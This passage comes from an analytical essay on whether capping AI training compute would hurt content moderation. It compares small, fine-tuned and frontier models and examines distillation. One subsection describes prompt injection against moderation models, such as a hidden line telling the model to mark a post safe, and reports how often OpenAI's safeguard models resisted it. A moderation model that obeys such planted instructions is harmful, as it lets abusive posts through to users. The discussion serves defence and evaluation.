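But human judgement may limit the score as much as model size does, because no model can score close to 1 on posts that careful people read differently. The two researchers who labelled the random posts at first disagreed on 31 of them, more than the number they finally judged unsafe. If all 31 disagreements were about whether the post was safe, scoring one researcher's first labels against the other's would have given an F1 of at most 0.64. Gemini scored 0.60 against the final labels. Some of the disagreements may have been only about the kind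 of harm, in which case the researchers did better than this.

The models also classified some posts differently. One post joked that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labeled it a threat because it advocates violence, while Qwen labeled it safe because the policy protects provocative political opinion.

### OpenAI's small models against GPT-5

ModerationBench compares general-purpose models that were not fine-tuned for Bluesky. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes fine-tuned models. It evaluates gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI fine-tuned them to read a policy, reason about a piece of text and decide whether it complies. The report compares them with the original models without this fine-tuning, with gpt-5-thinking (then OpenAI's leading reasoning model)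 and with Safety Reasoner (the internal tool on which OpenAI based the new models).

In the main test, a model received several policies at once and passed only if it judged the text correctly under every one, so the scores look low. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model would need to be right 86 percent of the time on each to score 46 percent overall.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | F1, ToxicChat |
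|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Before fine-tuning, a model six times as large scored only 0.4 points higher on the main test than the 20-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score by 11.5 points. The larger model's lead grew to 2.7 points when both were fine-tuned, but the smaller one still matched gpt-5-thinking, a result that OpenAI called "especially surprising".

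On ToxicChat, a public test made from people's messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking beat both fine-tuned models by one or two points. OpenAI used only a short, handwritten prompt for this test. The larger model may have been better at filling in what the prompt left out, though a gap this small could have other causes.

The main test probably favours the fine-tuned models, because OpenAI wrote the policies, supplied the correct labels and had trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding agreement with OpenAI's own experts. Such agreement is useful to a platform that wants to enforce its own rules, but the result doesn't mean that the 20-billion-parameter model would beat GPT-5 under somebody else's rules.

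OpenAI recommends these reasoning models for new harms, subtle subjects and cases with too few examples to train a classifier. If a platform has tens of thousands of well-labeled examples, a dedicated classifier, which can be much smaller, may still do better.

These findings are consistent with those for CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat GPT-4o. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) also cites an earlier study of moderation in individual online communities, in which fine-tuned small models were on average 11.5 percent more accurate than larger ones. The larger models had higher precision than recall, while the small ones had higher recall than precision, so a platform that mainly wanted to avoid wrongful removals might still have preferred a larger model.

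### Specialised models can also do worse

A model specialised for moderation can perform much worse than the general model it was built from. Meta trained Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, to check chatbot conversations against a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts it scored 0.14, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model behind it, scored 0.44. Llama Guard 4 caught 10 violations and raised 104 false alarms. It also flagged 15 percent of the safe posts from news outlets, universities and similar accounts.

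Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy instead of its own raised its score only to 0.24. It still failed to flag insults that the policy clearly defines as rude and, often, non-sexual nudity that Bluesky labels. Its training seems to have fixed its definition of harm too firmly for new instructions to replace.

Shieldstral, a newer 3-billion-parameter model, was supposed to avoid this because its developers trained it to accept different policies. But it scored 0.13, against 0.35 for a general Mistral model. It caught 23 of the 24 violations but also raised more than 300 false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues had it answer ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm, and counted the post as unsafe if any answer passed the model's default threshold. Asking ten questions will produce more false alarms than asking one, and a higher threshold might have helped.

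Size may explain part of both failures. The Mistral model has 24 billion parameters, eight times as many as Shieldstral, and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion in total. The comparisons were therefore between small specialised models and larger general ones, and the larger ones did clearly better. But Gemma and Qwen, with about 30 billion parameters each, did better than Scout on the random posts, so a platform could have avoided the problem by choosing a better general model of modest size.

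How well a model moderates also depends on what it was trained to do. Llama Guard was trained to judge requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, which are very different from arguments on a social network. Fine-tuning an earlier version on local comments made it far better at judging Singaporean slang. A company may therefore get poor results from a ready-made "safety model" but excellent ones after fine-tuning on its own posts.

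### Tasks that remain hard at any size

On some difficult moderation tasks, larger models have barely improved on small ones. Reddit's communities write their own rules, on matters ranging from personal attacks to the format of a question about spreadsheets. *PluRule* (Kachwala and Tran, 2026) covers 13,371 violations from 1,989 of these communities, in nine languages. It reports that bigger models and more context brought only "marginal gains", and that general rules such as civility were the easiest to enforce.

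The PluRule benchmark pairs each violation with an acceptable comment from the same discussion. A model must recognise the acceptable comment and name the exact rule the other one broke. A program that always answers "no violation" gets 50 percent. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gives the published results as 51 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 55 percent for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning. With the most helpful context, GPT-5.2 reached 57.7 percent. Given only the comments, it identified the broken rule in 41 percent of violations and flagged 31 percent of the acceptable comments as violations.

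Showing a model how moderators had decided similar cases sometimes helped more than this increase in size. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. In six large Reddit communities, adding five similar past decisions to the full list of rules raised Jev's accuracy from 53 to 65 percent. On a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, accuracy rose from 29 to 52 percent. Across all the PluRule communities, it rose by only about five percentage points.

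Past decisions don't help every model. Laya, the other model in that study, gained little on PluRule as a whole and got slightly worse in the six large communities. In ModerationBench, showing models the most similar moderated posts made many of them flag far too many posts, especially as rude. A platform would have to test the method on its own model first, but no limit on training compute would affect its archive of decisions.

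The difficulty with hate speech is instead that it is rare. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues, trained native speakers labeled a representative sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. On average, only 0.29 percent were hateful, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

The tools tested were widely used small classifiers, Google's Perspective tool and GPT-5.1, none of them fine-tuned for the task. GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones, and the best of the older tools had much the same trade-off. Many of these tools' false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group, and others were tweets that quoted hateful language to criticise it.

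The older tools were still good at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent that scored highest, so human moderators could find that half by starting at the top of the list. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing English tweets this way, while prioritizing popular ones, could prevent 80 percent of users' exposure to hate in English for about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. They conclude that so much hate stayed online because of how the company used its resources, rather than because of the limits of the technology.

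Their estimate assumes that reviewers act early enough to prevent the exposure, and it leaves out management and training costs. GPT-5.1 was also given only a short definition and one prompt, so a current frontier model with a detailed policy might do better. But the platform in this case could still have done more with tools far smaller than GPT-5.1.

### Where larger models have an advantage

#### Several violations in one post

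*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) cites earlier research finding that larger models are better at detecting nuanced hate speech that depends on context. Some of that research compared models that are tiny by current standards, so it provides little evidence about how a 30-billion-parameter model compares with a frontier model.

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested over 20 models on texts that often break several rules at once, such as an insult that is both racist and sexist. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did best at finding all the violations, but even strong models overlooked the rarer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every category counted equally, which gives drug abuse as much weight as the far more common insults.

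The test may overstate how well the top-scoring models moderate content. Three large models, including Claude Sonnet 4, supplied most of the labels, and human experts decided only the cases in which all three differed. A model that tends to label texts as Claude does would score well whether or not people agreed with it. A frontier model, Grok-3, created many of the texts by merging shorter ones, so they may not resemble ordinary posts.

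In a second task, models had to apply different rules in different settings, such as a livestream chat and a shopping site, and some rules permitted content that models usually treat as harmful. Grok-3 mini, a smaller version of its maker's main model, was among the top performers, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. A model's ability to follow unusual rules may therefore depend more on how it is trained than on its size.

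#### Less common languages

Larger models tend to be better at languages that are rare in their training text. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss-safeguard models on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. With reasoning set to high, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher than the smaller one in Spanish, 8 in Yoruba and 9 in Swahili. The questions test general knowledge rather than moderation, but a model that misunderstands exam questions in Swahili will probably also misunderstand insults in that language.

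This is one of the better arguments that a cap could hurt moderation, because platforms already serve speakers of these languages badly. But size alone has not solved the problem. In the Twitter study, models, including GPT-5.1, performed worst in languages from outside Europe. Singapore's experience suggests that local examples can make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller model, if someone pays people to collect and label them.

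#### Knowledge of the world

Some posts are harmful only because of a fact they leave out. A moderator may need to know that a quotation is invented or that a nickname refers to the victim of a crime. Without access to the web, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model correctly answered 30 percent of questions about public figures, compared with 14 percent for the smaller one. On a broader set of factual questions, they scored 14 and 7 percent.

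Neither model scored well enough to be relied on for checking facts, so a platform would want to give either one a search tool or a library of verified claims. That would remove much of the larger model's advantage in remembered facts. The larger model might still be better at noticing that a claim needs checking, but these tests did not measure that.

#### Deliberate evasion

Users can try to manipulate a language model that moderates posts by including instructions to it, such as a hidden line telling it to mark the post as safe. This is called prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests, the developer told a model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it do so anyway. The larger safeguard model followed the developer's instruction in 73 percent of cases and the smaller one in 51 percent.

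Fine-tuning had made both models more vulnerable. The untuned versions obeyed the developer in 78 and 64 percent of cases, and OpenAI does not know why the fine-tuned ones did worse. The test used ordinary chat, which OpenAI did not design the safeguard models for, so the rates may differ when a model judges posts. Still, the larger model clearly did much better in this test, and the fine-tuning that makes small models good moderators did harm.

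A platform could also train a small classifier to look for text addressed to a moderation model, or have a second model check the post with different instructions. Attackers would adapt to these defences too. If frontier models became nearly immune to such tricks while small ones did not, platforms would have a strong reason to want the larger models, at least for posts by people who had tried to evade moderation before.

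#### Video, conversations and campaigns

ModerationBench contains no video, and the researchers judged each post without the surrounding conversation or any page it linked to. The near-tie between Gemma and Gemini might not hold for a long video whose meaning depends on speech, images and captions together. ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter video model shows that a small model can do useful work moderating video, but a frontier model might still do better on the hardest cases.

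Large models may also moderate long conversations better than small ones, because harassment can build up over dozens of messages that each look harmless. This is uncertain, though, because extra context improved GPT-5.2's score on PluRule by less than three points. The gain may have been small because those violations were mostly visible in the comment itself, or because even GPT-5.2 made poor use of the rest of the discussion.

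Detecting coordinated campaigns depends even less on reading one post well. If fifty accounts publish the same innocent-looking message within a minute, a platform can detect the pattern with ordinary statistics. Twitter removed scams far more often than hate speech in 2022. Of 147 scam tweets in one part of the study, 78 disappeared because Twitter suspended the account and only 5 because someone deleted the tweet. Suspended accounts were typically new and had few followers, information that a moderation system can use without a language model. A larger model might help investigators connect accounts that deliberately vary their wording and timing, but it would need access to the activity of all of them.

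## Do small models need large ones in order to be built?

CoPE, the 9-billion-parameter tool that matched GPT-4o at moderation, got much of its skill from larger models. A tool running on GPT-4 labelled most of CoPE's training posts. Its base model, Gemma 2 9B, belongs to a family that Google built partly by training small models to imitate larger ones, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports. A critic of compute caps can therefore argue that small models look good enough only because they were trained with help from large ones. On this argument, if governments stopped the training of large models, today's small models would still work, but their successors would have nothing better to learn from, and progress in small models would eventually stop too.

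Larger models make small ones much quicker and cheaper to build. But a cap on new training would leave the existing large models available as teachers, and moderation tools often do well with teachers far less capable than the most advanced models.

### How one model teaches another

Researchers call this kind of training distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. To make a moderation tool this way, a developer would:

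1. collect a large number of unlabelled posts;
2. have the teacher read each post with the policy and give a verdict, sometimes with its reasoning;
3. throw out answers that look wrong, such as those that contradict a human label;
4. fine-tune the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

The platform then runs only the student, which is much cheaper.

In the simplest version, the student learns from the teacher's verdicts as if people had written them. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match those instead. The error on one example is then

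L = −Σ pₐ ln qₐ,

where pₐ is the probability the teacher gives to answer a, qₐ is the probability the student gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the teacher puts a 70 percent chance on a post breaking the rules, and the student puts 90 percent. The error is −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1), or about 0.76. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the student also puts 70 percent on a violation. Training on the bare verdict "violation" would push the student toward 100 percent, and it would never learn that the post was a borderline case.

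Developers can also mix this error with the ordinary error on the true answer:

L_total = (1 − λ) × L_ordinary + λ × L_teacher.

With λ at 0 the teacher has no influence, and with λ at 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

Large models can help at two stages. When a company trains a small base model, a large model can supply a probability for every possible next token, over trillions of tokens of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model's probabilities, according to *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). When a company makes the final tool, a large model can label posts, invent new examples or grade the small model's answers. This second stage takes only thousands or millions of examples, so a small company can afford it.

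The substitute for a teacher model also depends on what is being trained. For a moderation tool, people can label the posts themselves. People could not write out probabilities for trillions of tokens to train a base model, but it can learn from ordinary text without them, as most early language models did.

### What teachers have added to moderation tools

In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to judge images and their accompanying text, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the teacher. Three programs helped both models by reading the text in an image, describing the image and listing the objects in it. For each post, Gemini wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the team trained Gemma on one that reached the correct verdict. If all ten were wrong, they saved the post for a later round of reinforcement learning.

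| F1 score | Hateful memes | Hateful tweets | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B as released | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned without the teacher's reasoning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning without the teacher's reasoning, apparently on human labels alone, raised F1 by an average of 0.17. The teacher's reasoning added about 0.03 more, though some of that may have come from the three helper programs. The reasoning also slowed the student, which took 1.67 seconds to judge a tweet with all three programs, compared with 0.13 seconds for the original model. Without the teacher, a platform would have lost a small part of the improvement.

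Google's advertising business relied much more heavily on a teacher. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for advertisements that are offensive only when paired with a particular search, such as a revealing dress shown to someone looking for a child's graduation outfit. Google checks about 100 billion pairs of searches and advertisements a day, which is far too many for a large model. Offensive pairs are also so rare that human raters struggle to stay attentive and consistent.

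The team fine-tuned a Gemini model on their human labels. That model then labelled billions of pairs, and the team trained a small, fast student model only on those labels. In a live test, the student model cut the offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80 percent compared with the previous filter, without increasing false alarms.

The previous filter was trained only on human labels, but it also had a simpler design, so the teacher may not account for all of the student's improvement over it. The teacher probably accounts for most of it, because when the team trained more complex designs on the human labels alone, the models often became more confident in their mistakes. Another Gemini model judged the live test and could have made the same mistakes as the teacher, but the student also scored more than twice as high as the old filter on a test set labelled by people.

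Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. A customer of its *Gemini Distillation Service* uploads prompts without answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes several responses to each. The service then trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on the responses and the reasoning behind them. Google recommends at least 1,000 prompts and allows up to 50,000. The service is in early access and handles only text, but it would suit a platform that has many posts and no one to label them. Google warns that the output of the teacher model, here Pro, limits the quality of the student model, here Flash. A training cap that prevented a better Pro model would therefore also limit what these customers could build.

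### Can people replace the teacher?

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, measured how many human labels a teacher can replace. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on one collection of hateful posts and adapted it to another. They did this for six pairings of three collections, using labels from a teacher, from people or from both. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

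| Teacher | Teacher's own AUC | Student, no new human labels | Student, 200 human labels | Student, 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A good teacher helped the student a lot when there were few human labels, but hardly at all when there were 2,000. With 2,000 labels and no teacher, the student did slightly better than Llama 3 itself. Tonneau and colleagues assume that labeling 100 short posts costs $20, so 2,000 labels would cost $400. Trained experts cost more, and at Meta they take months to label a few thousand posts. Losing a teacher could therefore delay a new tool by months, but a platform could still build it.

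Human labels also corrected the teacher's mistakes. Even among Llama 3's high-confidence labels, 7 percent were wrong in one collection, 24 percent in another and 35 percent in the third, where nearly all the errors were false alarms. This result may partly reflect the collections' different definitions of hate. On one collection's official test set, however, Llama 3 still outperformed every student the team tried, including those trained with human labels.

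Expert labels worked slightly better than a large model's in a study of tweets about computer security. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, had Llama 3.3 70B label 11,451 tweets, which would cost less than a dollar at the rate they measured. Four small models trained on those labels had an average F1 of 0.93. The same models averaged 0.95 when trained on only 1,497 tweets labelled by experts. Training on both sets gave 0.94, and for most of the models, adding Llama's labels to the experts' slightly lowered the score. The test probably favoured the expert labels, because the same experts had labelled the test tweets.

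The main advantage of a teacher model is therefore its low price. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites an experiment in which labels from GPT-3.5 cost about a twentieth as much as labels from hired annotators. That saving would matter to platforms that already struggle to pay for moderation, especially in languages for which they have few reviewers. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, so labelling at that price would still be available under a cap.

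### Does a better teacher make a better student?

Busbridge and colleagues, who mostly work at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and found that a student's loss roughly follows

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. The team fitted A, B, α, β and γ to their results. The second part of the formula measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. It shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more tokens, but the factor G grows as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

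Suppose a better teacher has a loss of 2.0 instead of 2.2. If the imitation gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the student's loss improves from 2.4 to 2.3. If the gap grows to 0.5, the student's loss worsens to 2.5. Busbridge and colleagues found in their experiments that improving the teacher past a certain point made small students worse. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected the teacher's loss.

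Experiments on mathematics also show that the best teacher is often not the strongest model. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write solutions to 5,000 problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the teachers and two of the students.

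| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91 | 56 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88 | 48 | 67 |
| QwQ-32B | 85 | 61 | 77 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87 | 62 | 77 |

The smallest teacher was the best for the small student and nearly the best for the larger one. Both students are Qwen models, and they learned better from other Qwen models than from OpenAI's, whose style of reasoning was less like their own. *OpenThoughts* (2025) likewise found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in both mathematics and programming, although R1 was the stronger model.

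#### One student, successive teachers

The most direct way to estimate how much a cap would set back small models is to train the same student model with an older teacher and then with its successor. The few such experiments gave very different results.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) used either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 to help build simple classifiers for hate speech and for replies that argue against it. With one common type of classifier, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 raised the average score on five datasets from 0.56 to 0.67. The improvement ranged from 0.01 on one dataset to 0.31 on another. Much of the 0.31 gain came from no longer using Llama 2, which had lowered the classifier's score on that dataset.

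*Klear-Reasoner* compared students taught by two versions of DeepSeek-R1, released in January and May 2025. With the newer teacher, the student's score rose from 68 to 74 percent on one year's questions from an American mathematics competition and from 50 to 65 percent on the next year's, but by only two points in programming. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer V4-Flash as the teacher of a student with 7 billion parameters. The student's score on easier mathematics rose from 80.6 to 81.0 percent, a difference that could be chance because each teacher had only one run.

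These results partly support the objection. A cap that had limited teacher models to Llama 2 or the first DeepSeek-R1 would have made some student models considerably worse. Moderation would probably benefit less from the next generation of teachers, because people disagree about many posts and a teacher cannot supply a correct answer where none exists. Nobody seems to have tested this with the frontier models of 2026.

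### What a cap would leave in place

Under a cap, the best available teacher would stay the same, and students could improve until they had learned what it could teach them. Some are already close to that limit. The BERT student that learned from Llama 3 came within about 0.01 of its teacher's AUC. But that teacher has only 8 billion parameters, and a developer could choose from many stronger models that already exist. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used a teacher that scored only 0.52 on the paper's own test, though this was the best result among the specialised safety models it compared.

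On harder tasks, the student's size often limits its performance more than the teacher's ability does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares students of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, where R1 scored 80 percent. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, the one with 7 billion scored 56 and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29. A stronger teacher might do little for the smallest of these. However, narrow tools can still work after losing much of their general ability. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) shrank models for work with financial news and found that general knowledge collapsed well before performance on the task did.

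Developers can also get better results from a teacher model they already have. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) had GPT-4o give several possible labels when it was uncertain, then used a small model to choose one. This improved on GPT-4o's single labels by 8.8 percent. In *CHSM8* (2026), a project that describes how people play chess, a 1-billion-parameter student learned to label games from a 31-billion-parameter teacher. The student copied the teacher's mistakes at first, and 4.5 percent of its labels contradicted the facts of the game, compared with 4.7 percent of the teacher's. After the developers cleaned the training data, the student's rate fell to 0.5 percent.

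#### New base models without new teachers

The reply is harder to defend for base models, because human labels cannot replace a large model's outputs in training them. But Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the small model gets enough text and compute. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher model already exists or has other uses, and many teachers would already exist under a cap.

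Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If training a model like Gemma 2 9B without a teacher model took three times as much compute, it would require about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would forbid that training run, but a cap of 10^25 FLOP would easily allow it.

A strict cap could also limit distillation, because the teacher has to process every token the student learns from. A teacher that uses 37 billion parameters on each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to process Gemma 2 9B's 8 trillion training tokens, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. The student's own training takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors counted both, the total would be about 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's limit. Governments that wanted to protect small models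 would need to decide how to count the teacher's share.

#### Teachers that had teachers

Good teachers can be small enough to train under almost any cap, as Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was. A critic could answer that such models are good only because they learned from larger ones. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), for example, trained students with under 1 billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. One student learned from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 75 on summaries. A student taught by an ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 57, about the same as a student with no teacher. The first student's extra skill therefore came from R1, by way of the Llama model.

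This shows that somebody had to train R1, or something like it, but not that anyone has to train a larger successor before developers can build more tools of the same quality. The critic's argument is strongest for tools that need a skill no existing model has.

### The dispute over Chinese models

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. If Chinese models depend on American ones, that would suggest developers outside the frontier companies cannot make much progress alone.

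Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). American officials had made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, but researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers in turn building products on Chinese open models.

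Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. We would expect such a lag if Chinese developers waited for each American model and copied it, but it might also arise if they worked independently with less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is right, distillation helps these companies a good deal but doesn't explain all of their progress.

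Even if Moonshot depends heavily on larger models, that would be little evidence that moderation tools do. Moonshot needs a teacher near the frontier because it is trying to match the world's best general models, while a company that filters harassment needs a teacher that can recognise harassment. The accusations also suggest that a teacher's existing abilities can be passed on with relatively little of its output. Epoch AI says that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that distilling DeepSeek-R1 can take as few as 4 billion. With requirements that low, many developers could keep using the same teacher for years after a cap.

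Developers who use a large model to train a small one would still need access to the large model. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, and fear of distillation gives them a reason to do so whether or not training is capped. A moderation company that lost access to every closed model would have to use an open-weight model as its teacher. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

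## Which specialised uses do gain from the largest models?

More capable general models have brought large gains in diagnosing difficult illnesses and finishing long projects, and in 2026 they began to compete with specialised models at designing proteins. Small models suit content moderation because most of it is sorting short texts into a few categories, and small fine-tuned models also do well at sorting legal and medical text. Many of the tools that critics of a cap worry about do other work, such as forecasting storms or diagnosing patients. The best-known weather and protein-structure models depend little on language models of any size.

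### Sorting legal and medical text

Legal scholars who study courts record the same kinds of facts about thousands of decisions, such as who appealed, who won and the area of law. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues turned two hand-coded databases of American court decisions into 260 classification tasks. The first version, from 2024, compared GPT-4 with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

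| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, untuned | 58.4% |
| GPT-4, untuned | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 81.9% |

Fine-tuning cut the larger Llama model's lead over the smaller one from 16 points to less than 2. The team used about 500,000 examples, or 2 billion tokens. Training the smaller model on that text once takes about 10^20 FLOP, far below any proposed limit. A 2025 revision added GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and small fine-tuned models also beat them. A few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough.

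The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial models, because the fine-tuned models had seen how the scholars applied each category, including conventions that nobody could guess from a short description. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might have performed best, although the tiny gap between the two fine-tuned Llama models suggests that its lead would have been small.

Hospital records give a similar result. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested models on five prediction tasks, using 668,331 notes from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning, both general and medical models had an AUC between 0.37 and 0.72 on four of the five tasks (random guessing gives 0.5). They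 did better only at predicting deaths.

The team then trained its own small models, called Lang1, on a mixture of hospital notes and web text. After fine-tuning, the version with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by about 4 to 7 points, and untuned models up to 671 times its size by 2 to 24 points. General training text does not record which of a hospital's patients came back, so a larger general model cannot learn this from it. Training the 1-billion-parameter version on one pass over Lang1's 707 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so even MIRI's draft treaty would let a hospital train another such model without permission.

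### Specialised models that general models overtook

Specialised models have a worse record at answering hard questions. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial documents and general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT and GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* In one test, the models answered a series of questions about company reports, and many of the questions required arithmetic on figures from different parts of the report. BloombergGPT answered 43 percent correctly and GPT-4 answered 76 percent, although GPT-4 had no special training in finance. GPT-4 was also much better at judging whether financial news was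 good or bad. But a small conventional program beat both at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in loan agreements, a task it had been trained for.

In medicine the change took about six months. Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions, and in May 2023 the result, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.7 percent. In November, Microsoft researchers raised that to 90.2 percent without changing any of GPT-4's parameters, as they describe in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

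1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions, writing out its reasoning, and a program keeps the examples it got right.
2. For each exam question, the program finds the most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

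GPT-4 needed both its general ability and good prompting to overtake Med-PaLM 2. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 96 percent without Medprompt.

Med-PaLM 2 was a large general model with extra training, so its defeat doesn't show that medical training is useless. Jeong, Garg and colleagues tested the value of such training more directly in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), which compared seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from, using the best prompt for each model. When the prompt included three examples, the medical version was better in 12 percent of comparisons, worse in 38 percent and about equal in the rest. The general models had probably already been trained on much of the same public medical literature. Lang1's extra training included private records that the general models had not been trained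 on, which may be why it helped.

In medicine, it is still unsettled whether general or specialised models do better. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a study in Nature Medicine in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. However, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the clinical AI company OpenEvidence, achieved the first perfect score on the MedQA exam. That score is weak evidence about which approach is better, because Google researchers concluded in 2024 that about 7 percent of the exam's questions were unfit to use, for reasons that included missing information and wrong official answers. A perfect score on the original exam would require giving those wrong answers.

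### Predictions from scientific and sensor data

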